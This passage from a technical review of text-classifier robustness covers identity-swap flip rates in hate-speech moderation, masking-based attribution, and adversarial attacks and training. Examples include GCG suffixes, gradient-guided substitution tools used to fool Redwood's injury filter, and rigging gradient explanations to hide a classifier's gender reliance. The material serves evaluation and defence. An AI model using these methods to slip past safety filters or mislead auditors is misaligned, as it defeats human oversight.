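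Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek. Neither fall was statistically significant, and they conclude that the definition doesn't fix the problem. The definition clearly didn't remove the gap, but it may have reduced it, since the confidence intervals include a reduction of about four points in each model.

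Flips are also common in other judgements by language models. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about how call-centre workers had handled 3,000 real calls. When they changed details such as a worker's name, pronouns, manner of speaking or past scores, between 5.4% and 13.0% of answers flipped, depending on the model. Larger models tended to flip less, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added clues about the speaker's ethnicity to possible hate speech and also found larger models more stable.

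Some of these flips may be unrelated to identity. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026), a DeepSeek model changed its answers to medical questions about as often after a neutral edit as after an edit that only named a patient's cultural group. The other models never changed their answers after the neutral edit, which supports attributing their flips to identity.

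Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, put 125 group names into otherwise identical sentences, more than 1.3 million in all, and asked several language models for both a hate score and a label. The score at which a model switched to the "hate speech" label varied by group. Swapping the group name can therefore flip a model's label even when the score stays the same, which is impossible in a classifier with one fixed threshold.

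### Swaps that should change the label

Some swaps should flip the prediction. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that gives both the same label either misses an insult or flags a harmless remark.

They therefore measured toxic and non-toxic comments separately and relied mainly on the non-toxic ones. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps will make it harmless, whereas a harmless comment is less likely to become an attack when the group changes. They acknowledge exceptions, such as "black power" becoming "white power".

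They also tried applying the logit-pairing penalty only to non-toxic comments, so that the classifier could still distinguish groups in toxic ones. But with λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029 anyway, because the penalty had made the vectors for different identity words very similar and the classifier uses the same vectors in every comment.

This loss of information led to more missed toxic comments among those with identity words. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the correct label depended on which group the comment named.

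HateCheck avoids most of this difficulty by using templates that should have the same label for every group. Five people labelled each sentence, and if fewer than four agreed with the intended label for any sentence, Röttger and colleagues removed its template. A few of the flips Wang and Song found are still debatable. DeepSeek classified a threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, but the same threat against members of the other six groups as hate speech. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "trans person" draws attention to the group and makes a hateful motive more likely. That defence doesn't work for "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

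The correct label can also depend on the definition of hate speech. HateCheck's list of protected characteristics includes national origin but not immigration status. When Wang and Song added this list to the prompt, Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its output gave the reason that the list did not include immigrants. HateCheck counts these as errors because it treats immigrants as a group defined by national origin, but someone reading the definition literally might agree with Hy4's labels.

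### Flips in each direction

A flip rate counts a change from "hateful" to "not hateful" the same as the reverse. The formula that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues use, for example, records only whether two versions of a call received different answers. If changing a man's name to a woman's flipped 5% of the answers, the rate would be 5% whether the version with the woman's name got the worse answer in all of those flips or in half of them.

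Flips can be lopsided, as in the hateful templates from Wang and Song's study. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and the number of templates in which each model missed the version about women but caught at least one other version.

| Model | Templates with a flip | Women's version missed, another caught | Women's version caught, another missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 34 of 325 | 30 | 4 |
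| DeepSeek Flash | 20 of 325 | 16 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7 of 325 | 6 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 3 of 325 | 2 | 1 |

DeepSeek's flip rate is 6.2%, but it missed the version about women in 16 of the 20 templates. If it had missed one version per template and all seven groups were equally likely to be missed, it would have missed the version about women in about three. The counts for GLM and MiniMax are too small to infer much about direction.

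Averaging over all pairs of groups can hide a bias even more effectively. Suppose a classifier misses the version about women in 7% of hateful templates and makes no other errors. Swapping "women" for any other group then flips 7% of labels. But only 6 of the 21 pairs include women, so the average flip rate is 2%.

A signed difference in scores shows whether swapping an identity word raised or lowered the score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services by subtracting the score of a sentence about a marginalised group from the score of the same sentence about a dominant group. A negative difference means that the service rated the sentence about the marginalised group as more hateful. The average for "gay" was −0.24. Terms for Latino people often had positive averages, so the services tended to rate text about them as less hateful than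 the same text about white people.

Like overall accuracy, signed averages can hide flips, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Counting the flips in each direction separately avoids this.

Flips should also be counted separately for hateful and harmless text, because the same bias can affect the two differently. Amazon's service gave harmless sentences higher hate scores when they mentioned Muslims or Jews, but this effect vanished in hateful sentences. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that such differences generally shrink because other words have already pushed the score close to its maximum. In HateXplain, one of their two sources of test sentences, 85% of the sentences that contained the neutral identity words they tested were hateful. A single flip rate over such a dataset would mostly reflect hateful sentences, where the bias is hardest to detect.

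## What masking a token shows about its influence

Most words lack the obvious substitutes that identity words have, so the most common way to test an arbitrary word is to delete or mask it. This takes little compute and works for any word. But the result also depends on what the other words contribute and on how the classifier processes text with a deleted or masked word.

### Leave-one-out scores and decision flips

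A leave-one-out score is the fall in the probability of the predicted label when one word is missing. If $\hat y$ is the label that the classifier predicts for a text $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus i}).$$

A decision-flip test checks whether deleting words changes the label. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses two versions. One deletes only the top word in a ranking and counts the labels that flip. The other deletes words in ranked order until the label flips and records the fraction of words deleted. The table shows the results for a ranking based on attention weights and gradients, averaged over BERT and four other kinds of network.

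| Texts | Average length in words | Flips after deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 24.1% | 33% |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 22 | 6.0% | 77% |
| Full film reviews | 185 | 10.3% | 17% |
| News articles | 34 | 5.2% | 46% |
| Hospital records | 2,180 | 4.3% | 10% |

The share in the last column depends heavily on the ranking method. For one BERT classifier on full film reviews, it was 23% with leave-one-out scores, 43% with integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and 69% with the gradient times the input. As with TOGLL, even the lowest figure is only an upper limit on the share needed to flip a prediction.

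Comparisons between classifiers are harder to interpret. Chrysostomou and Aletras added a learned weight for each vocabulary word to their networks, and the share for tweets fell from 77% to 34%. They conclude that the new rankings are more faithful, meaning they better reflect what the classifier relies on. But the extra weights changed the classifier as well as the ranking, so the new classifier may depend on fewer words than the original.

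### Redundant words

Suppose a ten-word review contains both "brilliant" and "funny", and a classifier labels a review positive if it contains at least one of them.

| Words deleted | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Positive |
| "brilliant" | Positive |
| "funny" | Positive |
| Both | Negative |

If the probabilities are always 0 or 1, all ten words have a leave-one-out score of zero, including the two that decide the label. The scores then can't be used to choose which word to delete first. Deleting words in random order takes 7.3 deletions on average to remove both deciding words, although two would be enough.

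One solution is to measure a word's effect while randomly removing other words. "Brilliant" then changes the prediction in the half of cases where "funny" is missing, so its influence is 1/2. The eight irrelevant words still have zero influence. LIME, a popular explanation method, similarly deletes about half of the words at random, repeating this many times.

LIME deletes many words at once, which disrupts the text much more than deleting one. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested BERT classifiers on three tasks. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Some of that loss must come from the missing information, but some may occur because the remaining text is strange.

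### Text unlike the training data

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the problem with an extreme case. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask, which never appeared in the classifier's training examples, so the classifier's prediction depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Two training runs might both give "superb" a 90% probability of being positive, while one gives the mask 20% and the other 80%. The score for "superb" would then be 0.7 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, even though both classifiers treat the word identically.

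Hase and colleagues tested how much the removal rule matters by taking 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens out of texts in five ways. BERT and RoBERTa were most accurate when a mask replaced the tokens or when the network's attention skipped them. Averaging over likely replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. A plausible replacement can add false information as well as remove information.

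Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts with most tokens removed, keeping the original labels. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal rules, but lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar method that masks tokens in half of each training batch. Both methods produce a different classifier, which may have learned to rely on different words, so they can be used when building a classifier but not when auditing a finished one.

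The problem seems to be worse for general-purpose language models than for models trained on one task. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) altered 10% to 50% of the tokens in film reviews, using three ways of choosing which tokens to alter. They then measured the likelihood that two versions of Google's Gemma-2B assigned to the altered texts, and counted a text as abnormal if it was less likely than 99% of the original sentences.

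| Alteration | Abnormal for the general-purpose version | Abnormal for the version fine-tuned on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Plausible rewriting by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned version are only mildly reassuring because fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out. A text may therefore look normal to the model and still get an unreliable label. A single mask should also disturb a text less than these alterations did.

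### What iterative masking measures

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, argue that tests which mask one token after another should be called measures of "sensitivity to iterative masking", not of how well one can explain a classifier. They tested eight classifiers from *TCAB*, the collection of attacks, using about 200 texts for each. They ranked the tokens with integrated gradients and replaced them in order with the token for an unknown word until the label flipped. If text $k$ has $N_k$ tokens and flips after $C_k$ replacements, the fidelity over $K$ texts is

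$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}.$$

A text whose prediction never flips counts as if flipping it had required masking every token, so the last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it. Macro F1 measures accuracy with equal weight for each label.

| Task | Model | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Texts that never flipped | Tokens masked in texts that flipped |
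|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% | 24% |
| | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% | 67% |
| | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Toxic news comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% | 14% |
| | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate-change tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
| | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% | 16% |

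On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high, entirely because RoBERTa's label rarely flips. When RoBERTa's label does flip, it takes far fewer masks than flipping BERT's.

BERT's higher score reflects a weakness. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and masking words in a polite comment cannot make it abusive. If the sample had the same mix, BERT must have changed its label to "toxic" for about nine in ten of the harmless comments once enough of their words were masked. RoBERTa is mostly correct to keep its labels, but doing so lowers its score.

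Even with a good ranking of tokens, masking can fail to flip a prediction. One classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 72%, but masking more words raised it to 95%. The word "words" by itself also scored 95%. This classifier apparently treats a nearly empty text as positive, so masking cannot flip a positive review like this one.

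Crothers and colleagues also examined the networks' internal vectors. In film-review sentences, which averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved the vectors far from those of ordinary sentences. The same number of masks had much less effect on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens. The objection is therefore weaker for single-token flip rates on long texts than for iterative masking, but it still applies to single masks in short sentences.

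Masking can itself be a successful attack. In a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela, replacing "vote" with "election" changed the predicted topic from world news to business, and so did masking "vote", although neither change altered the correct topic. Crothers and colleagues recommend using these masking tests to compare explanations of one classifier, not to compare classifiers. They also recommend considering whether removing words should change the label at all.

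### Rankings that mislead

Iterative masking needs a ranking of tokens, and someone who controls the model can rig a ranking based on gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this by adding a small second network to a BERT classifier. They trained the second network to give every label the same probability, so it had little effect on predictions. They also trained it to have very steep gradients at chosen tokens. This is possible because a function can be small and still have a steep slope. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,t)$ to an output changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

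The combined model made the same predictions as the original on 99% of sentiment examples, but the share of sentences in which a stop word (a common word such as "the") had the highest gradient importance rose from 13.9% to 97.2%. In a classifier that relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians, the same method lowered the gradient importance of gender pronouns below that of an average word. It affected integrated gradients much less. In the sentiment classifier, the share for stop words stayed at 10.0%, although it rose to 46.7% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original network to have small gradients.

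This trick doesn't affect leave-one-out scores, because they compare the model's outputs and don't use its gradients. But a decision-flip test that deletes words in gradient order would delete stop words first, making the classifier seem to depend on many more words than it does. The gradient shortcut for estimating κ could also miss many flips.

Leave-one-out rankings can still be unstable. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, from April 2026, edited texts by adding typos, substituting synonyms, deleting or reordering words, and translating them into German and back. Its "flip rate" measures how often these edits change which word has the highest leave-one-out score, not how often they change the label.

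By this measure, BERT's explanations flipped in 47.5% of cases and RoBERTa's in 46.5%, although their predictions were at least 99% consistent. Four larger language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, had rates from 8.3% for the largest to 15.0%. These models differ from BERT and RoBERTa in both size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which explains the lower rates.

Edits that preserve meaning, such as synonyms and back-translation, changed the top word in about 3% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, compared with 83% for word deletion and 69% for reordering. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because the paper's formula compares the position of the top word before and after the edit. If the researchers applied it literally, deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even when the same word stayed on top.

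When a classifier is very confident and no single deletion changes its output much, the top-ranked word may lead by so little that any edit can change which word ranks first. A stable explanation isn't necessarily correct, since a method that always chose the first word of a text would be perfectly stable.

### Detecting attacks by masking

Sensitivity to masking can be useful even if it is a poor measure of importance. Crothers and colleagues found that in seven of their eight classifiers, successful adversarial examples needed fewer masks to flip the label. The TextFooler attack, for example, raised BERT's fidelity on film reviews from 49.1 to 87.9. An attack often depends on a few altered words, and masking them can restore the original label.

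Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, a study presented at the AAAI conference, built a detector on a related idea. It works as follows:

1. Rank the words in a text by the size of the gradient.
2. Mask each of the top 20 words in turn, restoring the previous one each time.
3. Measure how far each mask moves the text's vector, using $s_k = 1 - \cos(e, e_k)$, where $e$ is the average of the final token vectors before the mask and $e_k$ is the average after it.
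4. Pass the shifts and the importance scores, in their original word order, to a small recurrent network that has learned to tell attacked texts from normal ones.

The detector was tested with RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a related model) on three datasets and three attacks, using equal numbers of attacked and normal texts. Its accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations, compared with 84.2% and 85.7% for two earlier detectors. Accuracy was lowest, at 75.5%, when DeBERTa classified film reviews altered by BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to choose substitute words. A detector trained on another attack, DeepWordBug, which changes spelling, did poorly on BERT-Attack, with an F1 score of 0.65.

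Masking moved the vectors of attacked texts 1.93 times as far, on average, as those of normal texts. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the altered words, but the ratio was nearly the same, 1.88, when they masked random words. This suggests that the whole text has become less stable. The detector that used random masking also had an average accuracy of 77.5%, well above the 50% expected by chance. The detector with gradient ranking has another advantage because it receives the gradient scores as well as the shifts. Testing a detector with only the gradient scores would show how much masking adds.

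For some attacks, methods that ranked the altered words higher also tended to detect attacks more accurately. The correlation between ranking and detection accuracy was 0.655 for BERT-Attack, 0.517 for TextFooler, −0.103 for DeepWordBug and 0.365 across all attacks together. Each single-attack correlation comes from 24 combinations of dataset, model and ranking method. Because these combinations share datasets and models, the correlations are less certain than they would be with 24 independent results.

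The shifts caused by masking differ between attacked and normal texts. Detection requires only this difference, so the masked sentence doesn't have to be natural and the shift doesn't have to equal the word's influence.

### Removing a word or replacing it

Masking tests how the classifier would respond if the word were missing, while plausible replacement tests how it would respond if another likely word were there instead. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, draw this distinction and prefer replacement. They use BERT to estimate how likely each word $w$ is to fill the gap, then average the classifier's probabilities accordingly:

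$$\sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(\hat y \mid x \text{ with } w \text{ at position } i).$$

In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.890, while replacing it with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. The larger fall probably reflects the padding token more than the comma. Replacing a word with another word was also the only method that detected the effect of words that soften others. In a phrase such as "a bit disappointing", "bit" makes the criticism milder than likely alternatives such as "very" would.

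But replacing a word with BERT's guesses can hide the word's influence when the context makes it predictable. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose a classifier's probability is 0.9 with "hot" and 0.3 with any other word. The average, weighted by BERT's probabilities, is 0.9997 × 0.9 + 0.0003 × 0.3 = 0.8998, so "hot" appears to have almost no effect. Pham and colleagues found that the scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's last layer. The problem is common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on their three datasets.

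They also found that the usual evaluations favour the method that alters words the same way the evaluation does. Leave-one-out scored better when the evaluation deleted the top-ranked words, and replacement scored better when it replaced them. A fairer test deletes the top 10% of words from every text and retrains the classifier. Accuracy on film reviews then fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out rankings and to 76.2% with replacement rankings, so the words leave-one-out ranked highest were slightly more useful to the classifier. When they deleted 20% or 30% of words, the difference was not statistically significant. Plausible replacements did help LIME, which removes many words at once.

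Deletion is a reasonable way to measure a single-token flip rate if the question is whether a decision depends on a particular word being there. Replacement is better for testing how the decision would change if the writer had chosen a different word, which is closer to what Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell wanted to know about tasks. If a label flips when a token is masked, but not when it is deleted or replaced with any likely alternative, the mask itself probably caused the flip.

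## Flip rates and resistance to deliberate attack

Deleting, masking or randomly replacing a word shows how a classifier responds to changes that nobody chose for their effect. An attacker can try many changes and keep one that flips the prediction, so even a classifier with a very low flip rate may still leave an attacker many changes that work.

In a text of 30 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000, each token has 29,999 possible replacements, so there are about 900,000 single substitutions. If 0.1% of them flip the label, an attacker has about 900 to find. Guessing at random, the attacker would need 1,000 tries on average to find one, and about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. Ranking the candidates by gradient, as HotFlip does, can make the search much shorter.

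### When a flip rate limits an attacker

A flip rate is usually an average over many texts, and the flips may be concentrated in a few of them. Let $p$ be the flip rate for a random substitution, $M$ the number of allowed substitutions per text, and $S$ the share of texts that at least one substitution can flip. Then

$$p \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min(1,\, Mp).$$

The limits hold because each text that can flip adds at most 1 to the sum used to compute the average, which gives the lower limit, and at least $1/M$, which gives the upper limit. With $p$ = 0.1% and $M$ = 900,000, $S$ could be anything from 0.1% to 100%, so the flip rate gives almost no information about how many texts an attacker could flip.

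The upper limit is more useful when the list of allowed edits is short. If an attacker can choose only among five synonyms at each of 30 positions, $M$ is 150, and a flip rate of 0.1% over those synonyms means at most 15% of texts can flip. For swaps among the seven groups in HateCheck, $M$ is only 6.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to show that a text is safe. If even one of the 900,000 substitutions flips the prediction, the flip rate is at least 1 in 900,000. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes 2.7 million random trials without a flip, three times as many as testing every substitution once.

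The average flip rate is the right measure for accidental changes, such as typos or blurred photographs. It also limits how often an attacker can succeed with few tries and no information about the classifier. At a flip rate of 0.1%, ten random guesses succeed at most 1% of the time. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores, or practise on a similar classifier, can do far better. The single-word attack did so on hate speech, even after retraining had raised BERT's ρ above 90%.

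### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, encountered this gap when it tried to build a classifier that almost never failed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model to continue three-sentence extracts from fan fiction. A classifier based on DeBERTa rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce a physical injury, and the language model generated new ones until one passed. Injuries were an arbitrary stand-in for a catastrophe that a system must never cause.

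The filter rejected any sentence if the estimated probability of an injury was above about 0.2%. This strict threshold also removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but it hardly affected the quality of the stories. Filtered continuations won about 49% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, counting ties as half a win.

Of 100,033 ordinary test sentences, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these. After allowing for the repeated attempts, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 0.003% of the filtered system's outputs would contain an injury, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.007%. They thought this interval probably understated the uncertainty.

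They then paid people to write passages that described injuries but that the classifier would accept. Some used a tool that highlighted the tokens with the steepest gradients. Clicking on a token brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the injury score. Each click therefore tested sensitivity to a single token, although people could also combine edits or rewrite the text by hand. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95% intervals.

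| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading the filtered system's ordinary outputs would need to check about 33,000 to find one failure, which would take 93 hours at ten seconds each. People deliberately looking for failures needed only 20 minutes even without the tool, so most of the difference comes from searching deliberately.

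The comparison is not entirely fair, because people could write sentences that the language model would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly because they expect future AI systems might deliberately try to get around their filters.

Adversarial training means adding successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. The team did this in three rounds, with 1,492 examples that people wrote unaided, 12,514 paraphrases by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 rewrites made with the tool. These counts include some attempts that did not contain an injury. The time needed to find a failure roughly doubled, as the table shows.

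On ordinary text, however, the original classifier and the three retrained versions each missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, so this test could not have detected the improvement. It also did not reveal that a person could still make the final version fail in under half an hour.

Ziegler and colleagues found some evidence that the improvement went beyond memorising a few examples. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that people had written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses existed before retraining.

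In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz, published a more cautious account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which said that the original announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its goal. Much of the apparent gain might have come from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' writing, without becoming more robust to anything else.

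Two follow-up results supported this doubt. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out rewrites harmless, although most of them contained injuries. A member of the team also spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a character plainly and gruesomely dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

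dmz did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline injuries, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones that it got wrong. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the final round of attacks, which let people reuse the same tricks. More frequent updates might have forced them to find new ones.

### Model size and computing power

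The injury classifier had 304 million parameters, and a larger one might have been harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research group FAR.AI, tested this with classifiers of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The study used the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families of language models on six tasks, including detecting spam and classifying film reviews.

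Their main attacks changed a text only by adding ten tokens to the end. One drew all ten at random, and drew ten new ones if the label did not flip. The other, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), used gradients to find promising single-token changes to the suffix, tested a batch of them, kept the best, and repeated the process.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token suffixes, so neither attack can try more than a tiny fraction of them. The random attack's success rate means little without the number of tries, because it depends heavily on that number. If each random suffix has a 0.1% chance of flipping a text, ten tries succeed 1% of the time and 1,000 tries succeed 63% of the time.

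Resistance to random tokens also gave limited protection against optimised ones. When Howe and colleagues trained small models on random suffixes, the GCG attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less from this training.

Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG flipped nearly 100% of correctly classified texts for the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% for the largest, which has about 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size also seemed to help the Qwen models on film reviews but not on spam.

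Accuracy on ordinary texts would not have predicted this. The smallest and largest Pythia models were at least 98% and 99% accurate on spam. (The attacks were stronger on some tasks than on others, so these results can show which sizes were more robust on one task, but not whether spam filters are easier to fool than review classifiers.)

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more total computation because each round used more.

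The protection depended on where the attack inserted its tokens. After training on suffixes, the larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, but no model was reliably robust when they came at the beginning. A classifier can therefore have a low flip rate at the positions it trained on and remain vulnerable elsewhere.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let $C_{\text{def}}$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $C_{\text{att}}$ the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic axes, their results for spam roughly followed straight lines, which means that

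$$C_{\text{att}} \approx k \cdot C_{\text{def}}^{\,s},$$

where $s$ is the slope and $k$ is a constant for each model. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

Even with a slope below 1, an attack can take more compute than the defence, depending on $k$. As models grew, the curves moved in the defender's favour. Extrapolating from one defence and a few attacks, Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. The defender also needs to train the model only once, whereas this version of GCG has to find a new suffix for every text. However, the slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

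### One-word and many-word attacks

An attacker who fails to flip a label by changing one word can change more. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* tested attacks that replaced or deleted words until the label flipped. The paper's counts imply about 2,350 one-word changes among 6,503 successful attacks, or 36%, although an appendix describes them as the majority. One was therefore probably the most common number of words changed, but not enough for most texts.

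Attacks succeeded with one to three changes most often against the older recurrent network, less often against BERT, and least often against a RoBERTa model that had undergone adversarial training. At four or more changes the order reversed. Almost every attack eventually succeeded, so a model with fewer successes at one to three changes had to have more at four or more. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that RoBERTa was the easiest to fool with a long attack.

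Suppose an attack flips 98 out of 100 texts for each of two classifiers. For the first, 70 texts flip within three changes and 28 need more, while for the second, 50 flip within three changes and 48 need more. The attack has more successes against the second classifier in the "four or more" group only because fewer texts flipped within three changes. Counting all the texts that flip within a given number of changes avoids this confusion. By that measure, the second classifier is more robust at three changes, and the two are equal when there is no limit.

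Single-word sensitivity can therefore predict how many times an attack must run the classifier without predicting whether the attack succeeds. On propaganda detection, BeamAttack succeeded on 97% of texts against both the recurrent network and RoBERTa, but it ran the recurrent network an average of 593 times per text and RoBERTa 10,287 times. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used a wider search against RoBERTa.

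The success rate depends at least as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of classifier. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on news articles labelled as credible or not credible.

| Attack | Recurrent network | BERT | RoBERTa, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (spelling changes) | 53% | 29% | 21% |
| BERT-Attack (word substitutions) | 98% | 96% | 67% |
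| BeamAttack (word substitutions and deletions) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RoBERTa would seem fairly robust if it were tested with only the first attack. An attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of texts that some allowed edit can flip, so a low rate may only mean that the search was weak or that few edits were allowed.

The rate is too high, however, if the edits change the correct label. When people judged a sample of BeamAttack's outputs, only 7% preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. Most of the supposed successes in that sample were therefore not adversarial examples. Nearly all of them came from attacks on RoBERTa in a fact-checking task, where changing one noun can make a true claim false, so the share that preserves meaning might be higher on other tasks.

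### Training against one kind of edit

Adversarial training usually uses one type of attack, but an attacker can use another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how well protection against one type of attack carries over to others. They studied models that give texts a score instead of a label: retrievers and rerankers, which find and sort passages for a search engine, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training.

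An attack on a scoring model can change its ranking, though there is no label to flip. For most of the attacks, success meant that an irrelevant passage ranked first or that a worse answer outscored a better one. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good passage counted as a success if it raised the score at all. The table gives the success rates of attacks against the reranker, with training methods in rows and attack types in columns.

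| Training | Typos and misplaced words | Tokens chosen by gradient | Plausible words | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos and misplaced words | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Tokens chosen by gradient | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

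Training on inserted text almost eliminated the success of attacks that used unrelated sentences but gave no protection against word changes. Training on typos or gradient-chosen tokens did not help against unrelated sentences. Protection carried over better between similar edits, particularly in reward models, where training on gradient-chosen tokens cut the success rate of typo attacks from 93.3% to 73.7%. The combined method, which also added noise to the token vectors, protected against the widest range of attacks, though a specialised method sometimes did better against the attack it was designed for.

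Most of the word attacks still succeeded because they could make up to 512 edits, so the number of edits needed is a clearer measure of resistance. Counting failed attacks as 512, attacks using gradient-chosen tokens needed an average of 62 edits to fool the original reranker, 178 after training against them, and only 52 after training on inserted text.

Tamber and colleagues also tested single edits, counting a failure whenever the edited text scored even slightly higher than the original. Individual training methods often did not lower the failure rate for other kinds of edit, while the combined method lowered it more consistently. Failures remained common when the edit was a plausible word, but some of those higher scores may be correct, since a new word can make a passage slightly more relevant.

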